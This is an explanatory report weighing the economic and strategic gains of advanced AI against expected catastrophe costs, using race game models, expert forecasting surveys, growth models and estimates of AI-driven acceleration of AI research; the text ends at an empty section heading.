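# Comparing the economic prize of advanced AI with its expected catastrophe cost

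## The two stakes and what comparing them requires

The prize of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is the income, health and power over rivals that a country, or the world, gains from the technology if no catastrophe follows. The expected catastrophe cost is the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would cause. A government that decides how fast to develop AI is weighing the prize against this cost, even if it doesn't explicitly estimate either.

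The racing stake is the part of the prize that a state gains by being ahead or loses by falling behind. If every country received the same AI on the same day, all of them would still have better medicine and cheaper goods, but the racing stake would be zero.

Both stakes depend on capability, meaning how much of people's work an AI system can do and how well. Forecasters need a more precise test. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a 2026 survey report from the Forecasting Research Institute, defines "artificial general intelligence" as a system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

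The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period before that period ends. With about eight billion people alive, that means more than 800 million deaths. Extinction, the death of everyone, is a separate and much worse outcome.

In an invented example, a new generation of AI would bring a country $50 billion but carries a 2% chance of a disaster that would cost it $1,000 billion. The expected catastrophe cost is 0.02 × 1,000, or $20 billion. This is an average over many such gambles; in any single one, the country loses either nothing or the full $1,000 billion. The prize arrives only if the disaster doesn't, so its expected value is 0.98 × 50, or $49 billion, and the gamble is worth $29 billion on balance. If the chance of disaster rises to 5%, the balance falls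 to minus $2.5 billion. The break-even point is a little under 4.8%.

### Why the comparison matters between states

If one government controlled all AI development, it could decide using that sum alone. With two governments, each gains its own prize but is also exposed to the danger the other creates. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) models this as a game in which two players decide whether to let AI systems design their own successors. The same structure fits any step that benefits the player who takes it and endangers both.

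The numbers in the version below are invented. A country that races gains 10 from AI, and one that holds back gains nothing. Each country that races imposes an expected catastrophe cost of 7 on both countries, so if both race, each bears an expected cost of 14.

| | B races | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A races | A: −4, B: −4 | A: 3, B: −7 |
| A holds back | A: −7, B: 3 | A: 0, B: 0 |

If B races, A gets −4 by racing and −7 by holding back. If B holds back, A gets 3 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get −4 each, though they would get 0 each if both held back. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Under the general test in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020), a player's outcomes must rank, from best to worst, as defecting alone (3 here), mutual cooperation (0), mutual defection (−4) and cooperating alone (−7).

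Whether AI competition is a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on the numbers, and changing just one of them can produce a different game.

| Gain from racing | Expected cost each racer imposes on each country | Both race | One races (racer, other) | Neither races | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 4 each | 7, −3 | 0 each | Both race and are better off for it |
| 10 | 7 | −4 each | 3, −7 | 0 each | Both race and are worse off for it |
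| 10 | 12 | −14 each | −2, −12 | 0 each | Both hold back |
| 16 | 7 | 2 each | 9, −7 | 0 each | Both race and are better off for it |

A country does better by racing if its gain exceeds the cost that its own racing imposes on itself. The two countries together do better by racing only if each one's gain exceeds twice that cost, because each also suffers from the other's racing. With a gain of 10, the dilemma therefore arises when the cost is between 5 and 10. If the cost is below 5, both countries are better off when both race. No treaty is needed if it is above 10, since a country that races hurts itself. The last row shows that a larger prize has the same effect as a smaller danger, because the result depends on the ratio of the two.

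Conitzer leaves out the racing stake by setting the effect of a rival's success, apart from the danger, at zero. Suppose instead that each country's racing also takes 5 in power from the other, and that the danger is again the mild 3. If both race, each now gets 10 − 5 − 6, or −1. Racing is still the better choice for each country individually, but they are now in a Prisoner's Dilemma at a level of danger that did not create one before. When both race, the power they take from each other cancels out, but the danger remains.

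The risks from two racers may not add up, either. Perhaps advanced AI is fatal in anyone's hands or safe in everyone's, so a second racer makes nothing worse. If the cost is 12 in that case, a lone racer gets −2 and its rival gets −12, two racers get −2 each, and two countries that hold back get 0. This makes the game a Stag Hunt, in which each country's best choice is to do whatever its rival does. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles regardless, the other might as well enjoy some too. Conitzer thinks reality probably lies between risks that add up fully and risks that don't add up at all. The difference matters for diplomacy because a government that is confident its rival will hold back has reason to do the same in a Stag Hunt, but would still be tempted to race in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

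*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds time to the comparison by modelling a race of many rounds. Two unsafe players earn 2 each per round, while two safe players earn 1 each. Leaving disaster aside, unsafe play is better for everybody, with a total of 68 over the whole race against 59 for safe play. But unsafe players also build up their own risk of disaster. Once that risk passes 1 − 59/68, or about 13%, mutual caution has the higher expected payoff, even though unsafe play remains tempting in every round.

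In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any moment, and they think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The danger depends on how far the most capable AI is above a safety threshold that advances at a steady rate. Below the threshold there is no risk. Above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any time, even during a pause. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side gains by abandoning). When it is high, pacing is the only equilibrium. In between, both are possible, so two identical pairs of rivals could behave differently. The danger of a given level of capability isn't fixed, since faster safety work lowers the risk from the same system.

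### The quantities a comparison needs

The invented tables skip all the hard measurement. To fill them with real numbers, an analyst would need:

- The gain, over a stated period, compared with a world that has less capable AI.
- Who gets it. A new cancer drug that spreads everywhere is a large gain for the world and a weak reason to race. Military superiority is the reverse, since one state's advantage is another's loss.
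- The probability of catastrophe, again over a stated period, and how much of it a country's own choice would change. Holding back removes only the danger that the country itself would have added.
- The size of the loss, which includes deciding whether to count only people now alive or also those who would have been born later.
- A common unit. The gain usually comes in dollars or percentage points of growth and the loss in deaths, and subtracting one from the other requires an exchange rate.
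- How each of these changes as AI becomes more capable.

The last item is easy to confuse with the others because a stake has both a level and a rate of growth. Suppose the prize grows by 10% and the expected catastrophe cost doubles with each step in capability.

| Capability step | Prize | Expected catastrophe cost | Prize minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 1 | 110 | 20 | 90 |
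| 2 | 121 | 40 | 81 |
| 3 | 133 | 80 | 53 |
| 4 | 146 | 160 | −14 |

The cost grows far faster than the prize from the start, but the prize is larger until step 4. At step 2, the prize is three times the cost, so people can be right to say that the danger is growing faster and also right to say that the benefits are still much bigger. Neither fact is enough to decide whether to go further, which depends on how much each step adds to the prize and to the cost. Moving from step 1 to step 2 adds 11 to the prize and 20 to the cost, so it's a bad move, even though the totals don't cross until step 4.

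The expected cost is the probability of catastrophe multiplied by the loss, so it doubles if either doubles and quadruples if both do. It can't keep doubling through probability alone, because probability can't exceed 100%.

### The panel and its three scenarios

Many of the available forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project with monthly surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. The panel then had 339 experts: computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. The organisers sought prominent people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so the panel is not a random sample of any profession. Members of the public also answer the surveys, as do superforecasters, who have a tested record of unusually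 accurate forecasts. Most of the superforecasters finished in the top 2% in some year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and the rest earned the title on a public forecasting site.

Respondents give numerical answers and explain their reasons in writing. Topics change each month, but the organisers repeat some questions. The eighth survey, in April and May 2026, repeated a question about AI's overall impact that the panel had been asked nine months earlier.

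Asking for the effects of "AI progress" would be useless if everybody had a different amount of progress in mind. LEAP therefore uses three descriptions of what AI can do by the end of 2030. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, use them too, in a separate survey of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and the public, and print the full wording. In condensed form:

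| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature like a capable PhD student, but rarely solves hard problems in a new way | Automated labs with human assistants quickly improve solar cells or fusion components | Cuts years of research to months, weeks or days, with results such as bespoke cancer cures |
| Freelance software work | About half of the jobs that take an experienced person 8 hours | Almost all jobs of up to 5 days | No human freelancer does better |
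| Writing | Respectable short stories; novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that a mainstream publisher could release after normal editing | Novels good enough for a Pulitzer |
| Acting on its own | Assistant's tasks of up to an hour; books a family holiday | Runs multiday projects with suppliers and budgets | Negotiates book and film contracts; manages a publishing company like a very able chief executive |
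| Robots and cars | Loads a dishwasher in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help; no car drives itself everywhere | Does the same in any US home at human speed; robo-taxis go wherever a human driver can | Works in any home in the world and fixes the plumbing on the way; robo-taxis are 99.9% safer than human drivers |

These descriptions cover capability, not adoption, since regulation or habit could keep a system out of offices it could run. A capability counts only if some AI system has it inexpensively and reliably. "Inexpensively" means that the computing costs no more than a suitable professional's 2025 pay for the same amount of time, and "reliably" usually means at least as reliably as people who do the job for a living. Progress could be rapid in software and slow in robotics, in which case respondents have to choose the best overall match.

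The wording of the scenario questions affects how to read the numbers. The 2025 LEAP question was what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match. Karger and colleagues asked for the probability that each scenario would be the panel's most common choice. The answers to these questions can differ widely. A person who is certain that 40% of panelists will pick "rapid" and 60% "moderate" should answer 40% for "rapid" on the LEAP question and 0% on the other.

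### Conditional forecasts, medians and means

An unconditional forecast is a person's estimate with everything taken into account. A conditional forecast is an estimate that assumes some stated event happens. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) contrasts asking whether the Democrats will win the next election with asking how a Democratic win would affect the chances of a stock market crash. In the AI surveys, the condition is usually one of the three scenarios.

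A person's unconditional forecast of a probability should equal the average of their conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely they think each scenario is. Suppose somebody gives the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and puts the risk of some disaster in those scenarios at 1%, 2% and 10%. The unconditional risk is then 0.5% + 0.6% + 2.0%, or 3.1%, and most of it comes from the rapid scenario, which this person considers least likely. Karger and colleagues checked economic forecasts for this kind of consistency, and dropped a respondent's forecasts for an outcome if the unconditional one lay outside the range of the conditional ones and the respondent didn't revise it.

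A comparison of growing stakes needs conditional forecasts, since they give a value for the prize or the danger at different levels of capability. But at most one of the three scenarios will come true, so nobody will ever be able to score the forecasts for the other two. The rapid scenario might also differ from the slow one in ways other than AI, such as greater international tension, so the gap between their forecasts may not be purely the effect of AI.

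The word "median" has two meanings in these surveys. A forecaster's median is the value they think the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, just as their 25th percentile is the value they think the outcome has a 25% chance of falling below. The median expert is the one whose answer is in the middle when all the experts' answers are ranked. Murphy and colleagues mostly report the median expert's own median. For the shares of the three scenarios, they report means (ordinary averages), because each person's shares add up to 100% and averaging preserves that total.

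When a catastrophe is unlikely but its losses would be enormous, the choice between the median and the mean forecast can affect the expected cost more than anything else. If five forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 40%, the median is 1% and the mean is about 9.3%. For a catastrophe that would cost $1,000 billion, the expected cost is $10 billion using the median and $93 billion using the mean.

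## How much growth advanced AI could bring

Most estimates of the prize start with gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces in a year. Forecasts of AI's effect on GDP vary widely. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a table of published estimates, lists an International Monetary Fund study at +0.2% a year and one from the research group Epoch AI at +30%. An economy that grows by 2% a year doubles in 35 years. At 5% it takes 14 years, at 10% about seven, and at 30% less than three.

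Much of the gap exists because the low estimates measure how much cheaper AI makes the work that people already do, while the high ones come from models in which AI also does the research that makes economies grow.

### Adding up cheaper tasks

The simplest method treats the economy as a long list of tasks and multiplies four numbers:

productivity gain = share of tasks that AI affects × share of those that are profitable to automate × saving in labour cost × labour's share of the total cost

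If food takes 20% of a household's spending and gets 10% cheaper, the household can buy the same things for 2% less money. The same calculation for a whole economy gives the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined.

Acemoglu (2024) gets the best-known low estimate this way in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. In round numbers:

| Input | Value | Running product |
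|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI affects, as a share of the economy | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those that firms can profitably automate within ten years | 23% | 4.6% |
| Saving in labour cost on those tasks | 27% | 1.24% |
| Labour's share of their total cost | 57% | 0.71% |

In their review of earlier work, Karger and colleagues report Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add 0.07 percentage points a year to growth. After ten years the gain would be about 0.7%, so an economy that would otherwise have grown by 21.9% over the decade would grow by 22.8%.

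Two of these inputs look shaky. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a custom system, while a language model can move from one office task to another at little extra cost. The 27% is an average from early experiments with writing and customer support. Because the inputs are multiplied together, modest disagreements about them can change the result a lot. Doubling each of the first three raises it eightfold, to 0.57 points a year.

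That is already inside the range of 0.5 to 1.3 points in *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024). Aghion and Bunel start from a broader set of tasks, those that the 2023 model GPT-4 could do with extra software built around it, and they vary how quickly firms adopt AI and how much of the work is profitable to automate. Reaching the top of their range with the formula above would take about 70% of tasks affected, 80% of those profitable to automate, and a 40% saving.

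*Miracle or Myth?* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), estimates that AI could add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Its model gives each sector its own exposure to AI and lets prices and demand adjust, and sectors that AI barely affects hold back the total. A second OECD study (Filippucci and colleagues, 2025) estimates 0.4 to 1.3 points a year over ten years in highly exposed countries. The ranges differ partly because the second measures labour productivity, or output per unit of labour, which usually rises by more than TFP because firms respond to better technology by buying more equipment. The standard conversion divides TFP growth by the labour share. With a labour share of 60%, the first range becomes roughly 0.4 to 1.0 points of labour productivity growth a year.

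The Penn Wharton Budget Model (Arnon, 2025) assumes that 40% of labour income is exposed to automation, twice the share of tasks that Acemoglu counts as exposed. It projects that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035, or about 0.15% a year, also about twice Acemoglu's result. But the gain reaches only 3.7% by 2075, and in the long run AI adds less than 0.04 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Once firms have automated the work worth automating, the economy is a little richer but grows at close to its old rate. Aghion and Bunel likewise expect the boost to fade unless AI also automates the production of ideas.

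Task shares based on GPT-4 are also out of date. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem in AI research. The method also counts only tasks that exist today, so a cure for a disease that nobody can treat would add almost nothing to the estimates. The low estimates are reasonable for an AI that stopped improving a few years ago, but much less useful to a government deciding about the next generation of systems.

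### When AI also produces ideas

Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, builds up the more dramatic models from a simple one. Output is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

where A is the stock of ideas, K is machines and other capital, L is people, and α is the share of tasks that machines do. Because people save part of what the economy produces and turn it into more machines, a better idea pays off twice: it raises output directly, and the extra output buys equipment that raises output again. In the long run, income per person grows at the rate of growth of ideas divided by (1 − α).

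If ideas improve by 1.3% a year and machines do a third of the tasks, income grows by about 2% a year. With half of the tasks automated it grows by 2.6%, and with nine-tenths automated by 13%. Jones points out that this doesn't fit the twentieth century, when there was a huge amount of automation but both growth and capital's share of income stayed roughly where they were.

The second feedback runs through research. Suppose the number of new ideas each year equals research effort multiplied by A^φ, where A is the stock of existing ideas. If φ is positive, existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier. If it is negative, each new discovery takes more work because the easy ones have already been made. As long as people do the research, the growth of ideas depends on growth in the number of researchers, which the population limits.

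If machines do all the research, research effort can grow along with output, because adding researchers no longer means raising and educating people for 25 years. Output, in turn, grows with ideas. If capital keeps pace with output, the growth rate of ideas becomes proportional to A^φ. With φ at 0.5, growth is twice as fast by the time knowledge has quadrupled, so the next quadrupling takes about half as long, and the one after that about a quarter as long. These periods add up to a finite length of time, after which output in the model is infinite. If φ is negative, growth slows as knowledge accumulates, so fully automating research does not guarantee an explosion in this model.

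If machines also do every task in ordinary production, α equals 1 and output is A × K. The more ideas there are, the faster machines can multiply. Even if ideas improve at a steady 2% a year, the economy's growth rate rises by about 2% of itself every year. If ideas accelerate too, growth can again go to infinity. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, revised 2026) reviews models of this kind, which Karger and colleagues place at the most optimistic end of the literature.

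Where a model predicts infinite output, some limit it leaves out, such as energy or land, would eventually constrain growth, and the important question is how rich the economy would be by then. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) weighs these models against regulation, physical limits and the difficulty of getting AI to do what people want. If AI that can broadly replace human labour arrives, Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of explosive growth, meaning rates far above recent history, by 2100. They reached those odds by judging many arguments together, not by calculating them from the models.

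### Why slow tasks can hold everything back

Jones (2026) observes in *AI and Our Economic Future* that we have 100 million times more transistors on our desktops than people had in the 1970s, yet we are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix instantly, but someone still has to decide which one. Jones calls steps like this decision "weak links".

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one thing can make up for less of another. When σ is below 1, tasks are complements more than substitutes. If σ = 0.5 and AI supplies unlimited free output in tasks that used to account for a share s of GDP, while the work done in all other tasks stays the same, total output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s).

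| Share of GDP from tasks that become free and unlimited | Output is multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 2% (roughly software's share in the US) | 1.02 |
| 20% | 1.25 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 95% | 20 |

Infinite software would make the country about 2% richer, but raising the share of tasks AI does from 80% to 95% quadruples output. The gains are larger if the people whose tasks AI takes over move to the remaining ones, though most of the increase still comes from the last few tasks.

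These models also explain how automation could go on for 150 years without growth speeding up. In Jones's (2025) version, firms automate a constant fraction θ of the remaining human tasks each year. The same number of people concentrate on a shrinking set of tasks, so their effective labour grows at θ/(1 − σ). With σ at 0.5 and θ at 1%, that is 2% a year for as long as the process lasts. Workers can keep about two-thirds of national income because the tasks only they can do are scarce and essential. AI might well raise θ, which would accelerate growth. But if AI only replaces electricity and computers as the latest source of automation, growth could stay at 2%.

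Jones (2026) thinks an acceleration is distinctly possible, but that it requires automating the vast majority of the weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) takes the timescale in its title from that argument. Jones also argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers forward. An AI that is superhuman only at software is of limited use to an economy with many other bottlenecks, but a criminal who uses it to hack the financial system needs to break only one link.

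Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find that within individual tasks, the productivity of capital has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. Their forecasts are still cautious. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) reports their forecasts of output 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. It attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

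The weak-link argument is a strong objection to predictions of a boom from AI that excels at only half of all jobs. It is much weaker against AI that can do every job, including physical work such as plumbing, because hardly any weak links would remain. Historical data provide little evidence about how quickly AI would take over the last human tasks, since no past machine could run a laboratory or manage a company.

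### AI that speeds up AI research

AI research could be the first kind of research that AI automates. Cunningham and colleagues work out when this would become self-reinforcing, using elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing that results from a 1% change in another. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half as much computation. Higher efficiency changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it also yields more capable AI, which helps to find that improvement.

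Progress accelerates without more staff or chips if the two elasticities add up to more than 1. If they are 0.4 and 0.7, for example, a 10% rise in efficiency makes each year's improvement 11% larger. Improvements then grow faster than efficiency itself, so the percentage growth rate rises. If the elasticities added up to 0.9, the growth rate would gradually fall.

To put numbers on this, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite the condition as a product of three terms, which must exceed 1:

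- The return to research. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year while research inputs have also roughly tripled, so they set this term at 1.
- The increase in research effort from an additional unit of AI capability. There is almost no direct evidence on this.
- The response of capability to efficiency, which they put at 6.5, measured on an index of benchmark results from Epoch AI.

For acceleration to sustain itself, one additional point on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive (1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15). One point is the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

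The actual figure seems to be lower. Between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. Anthropic's staff reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true gain smaller still. But they also think the gain per point is rising, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing that goes to AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. The threshold also depends heavily on how fast research inputs grew. If they had grown fivefold a year instead of threefold, it would be about 23%.

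Even a self-sustaining acceleration might not show up in GDP. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capability, which helps with AI research and similar work where a computer can check the answer, from "broad" capability, which raises output in general. The acceleration requires only narrow capability, so it could produce a run of mathematical breakthroughs while work in hospitals and on building sites changes little. It could also stop after a short burst, because some improvements have a limit. For example, a program that uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast on that chip.

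A slower loop also runs through the economy. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. The loops add together, so an economy could pass the threshold even if no single loop is strong enough alone. This calculation depends partly on how much GDP rises with capability, and Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence on that.

### What forecasters expect

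The models differ so much that it matters which of them people believe. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Most of the 4,866 experts they invited did not take part, but weighting the economists to match the invited group made little difference to the results.

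The median forecasts for annual growth in US GDP were:

| | 2025–29, all things considered | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, all things considered | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

For 2025–29, economists forecast growth of 2.0% if AI progress is slow and 2.6% if it is moderate. Most government and private forecasts for those years are around 2%, so 2.5% is slightly optimistic. But these economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61% chance, so it is surprising that they expect so little from it. Their most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity and personal computers did. Karger and colleagues report that the economists also mentioned ageing populations,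 trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres.

An extra percentage point of annual growth adds up over time. The economists forecast that the US economy would reach $54.7 trillion in 2050 with rapid AI progress, compared with $43.7 trillion in their overall forecast. The $11 trillion difference understates what rapid progress is worth relative to slow progress, because the overall forecast already includes some chance of rapid progress.

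In the rapid scenario, economists expect labour productivity to be growing by 4.0% a year by mid-century, which would raise GDP growth. They also expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62% to 55%, which would lower it. Some of the economic prize would therefore come as free time or unemployment, depending on how this fall happens.

None of the economists surveyed is very sure how much growth to expect. For 2045–49 under rapid progress, the median economist's 10th percentile is 1.0% and their 90th is 7.0%. Karger and colleagues split the total spread in the economists' forecasts for 2025–29 into its sources. Each person's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario accounts for 79%, disagreement between people about that growth for 16%, and disagreement about which scenario will happen for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest is individual uncertainty about the scenario.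 They conclude that economists disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy, and far less about how capable it will become. Tom Cunningham, the lead author of the work on AI research above, had argued the opposite in 2025.

The 0.3% is less striking than it looks, because the economists' median growth forecasts for slow and rapid progress are only 1.3 points apart. They disagreed about the chance of rapid progress, with a quarter putting it below 7% and another quarter above 20%, but moving from 7% to 20% changes expected growth by less than 0.2 points. The odds would matter much more to someone who thought rapid progress meant 30% growth. Karger and colleagues concede that two people could imagine different things when they read the same scenario, and that the survey's charts of past growth may have pulled answers towards historical rates.

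Newer forecasts are a bit higher. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the results of the tenth LEAP survey, conducted in June and July 2026. If progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. Growth in these countries has averaged about 2% a year for two decades, and the economists in the earlier survey forecast the same rate for the US under slow progress. If slow AI progress would leave growth near 2%, rapid progress would add about three percentage points to annual growth by 2050.

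LEAP's 5% is close to the AI experts' 5.3% in the earlier survey and well above the economists' 3.5%. Only some of the panel's experts are economists, which may explain much of the difference.

Poorer countries fare worse. Emerging and developing economies grew by 4.4% in 2025, and the median expert forecasts growth of close to 6% in 2050 under rapid AI progress, about the same as in the 2000s. Some panelists argued that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off the usual route out of poverty. If they are right, a good part of a country's economic gain from AI will depend on how rich it already is, regardless of who builds the AI.

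### Effects so far

Fortune (2025) reported a calculation by the economist Jason Furman that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of US GDP but accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Furman thought the economy would still have grown without the AI boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and growth elsewhere might have made up for about half of the boom's contribution.

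A year later, Furman (2026) gives a much smaller estimate in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. He uses the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to simulate what would have happened without the building of data centres, and finds that this construction has raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The effect is small mainly because of imports. If a company buys $100 million of foreign chips, investment and imports both rise by $100 million, and GDP doesn't change because statisticians subtract imports. The boom also raised share prices, which makes shareholders spend more, and including this brings the effect to about 0.6%. Much of that could disappear if share prices fell.

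Neither number measures the benefit of AI, which comes from what people do with it. Building data centres is part of the cost. Furman leaves that benefit out of the simulation, and describes the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large".

Other evidence points the same way. Furman guesses that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019, according to 冯 (2026) in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. That averages less than 0.1 points a year, close to Acemoglu's figure, though most of the gain presumably came towards the end. Furman expects labour productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year and dismisses talk of 10%. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find small effects so far, and think the recent pickup in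 productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the pickup disappears after adjusting for the business cycle.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected a 1.4% gain in productivity over the next three.

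Both the low forecasts and the more optimistic accounts predict slow early progress. Firms often become less productive when they first adopt a new technology, because people spend time working out how to use it. Furman thinks perhaps a tenth of firms have got past that stage, and that most haven't seriously started. The measurements are good evidence that AI hasn't yet transformed the economy, but no economy has yet had AI that can do most research, so they are weak evidence about what would happen then.

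### What GDP leaves out

GDP counts what people pay for things, which can be much less than the benefit they get. If somebody uses a free chatbot every day for help with their taxes and their child's homework, the direct contribution to GDP may be close to zero, even if they value it highly. It could be negative if they used to pay an accountant. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, expects the gap between price and benefit to widen as AI makes useful things abundant, because the price of a digital good can fall towards zero while its benefit stays very large.

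One way to measure the missing part is to ask people how much they would need to be paid to go without something. The LEAP panel forecast the average answer among American adults who use chatbots. The median expert and the median superforecaster both forecast about $450 a month ($5,400 a year) for 2026, and $1,500 a month ($18,000 a year) for 2030 if progress is rapid.

At $5,400 a year per user, every 100 million users come to $540 billion a year. That is about 1.8% of a $30 trillion economy, or six times Furman's estimate for the data centres. Some of it is already in GDP, through subscriptions and faster work, so it can't simply be added to GDP.

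There are other reasons to be careful with these figures. They are forecasts of what a survey would find, and panelists noted that a minority of heavy users with extremely high answers pulls the average far above what a typical user would accept. Similar experiments in 2019 put the value of search engines at $17,530 a year, email at $8,414 and digital maps at $3,648. These total almost $30,000, more than a third of the median US household's income. But people answer each question as if they could keep everything else, and someone who has lost their search engine will value their email and maps differently. The method gives a reasonable idea of what one person would lose by giving up AI on their own, but it's a poor guide to what a country would lose if everyone gave it up together.

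GDP also misses longer lives, and the panel expects Americans to live ten years longer by 2100 with rapid progress than with slow.

If the prize is measured by reported life satisfaction, the panel's forecasts imply that it is close to zero. Average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10 in 2025, and most of the panel's median forecasts for 2040 are between 5.5 and 5.6, whether AI progress is slow or rapid. Panelists pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had moved the average much. They also doubted that the new wealth would be widely shared, and some expected a crisis of purpose.

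## How much military and strategic advantage it could bring

Military and strategic advantage is the hardest part of the prize to quantify, mainly because it is relative. A country makes an absolute gain if it ends up with more than it had before, and a relative gain if it improves its position compared with its rivals. If only one navy has a new sensor that can track its rival's submarines, it becomes more secure by making its rival less secure. If both navies get the sensor, neither has an edge and both have submarines that are easier to sink.

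For the world as a whole, then, military and strategic advantage roughly cancels out, even though it could be most of what a single country has at stake in the race. It also has no market price, because nobody sells the ability to win a war or make a rival back down. Analysts have to use substitutes, such as the size of an economy, the length of a lead in months, spending, war games and the judgement of people who work in national security.

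### From a growth gap to military power

Suppose two countries have equally large economies, and AI lets one grow by 10% a year while the other grows by 2%. After ten years, the first economy is 2.59 times its original size (1.10^10) and the second is 1.22 times its original size (1.02^10), so the first is about 2.1 times as large as the second. The slower country's economy has grown by 22%, but its share of their combined output has fallen from 50% to 32%.

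The ratio depends heavily on the growth rate and the number of years:

| Growth of the faster country (the other grows by 2%) | Ratio after 10 years | Ratio after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 5.8% | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 10% | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 11 | 128 |

The 5% is the LEAP panel's median forecast for advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid. The 5.8% adds 3.8 percentage points to 2%, because simulations by the research organisation RAND for 2025 to 2045 suggest that embracing AI agents could raise growth by that much. If both countries adopt the same AI, both grow faster, the ratio stays at 1 and no gap opens up.

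Having 2.1 times the output also doesn't mean having 2.1 times the military power. If both countries spend 3% of GDP on defence, the faster one has 2.1 times the budget by the end of the decade, but the slower one could match it by spending 6.4%, though it would be painful. Armies also fight with equipment bought over many years. If the two budgets start out equal, the faster country spends only about 1.5 times as much in total over ten years, and the equipment both sides owned at the start narrows the gap further.

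Nuclear weapons further weaken the link between economic growth and military advantage. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack doesn't lose that ability just because its rival's GDP doubles. But a breakthrough that revealed where its submarines were could shift the military balance before any gap in economic growth appeared.

### Whether a lead widens or closes

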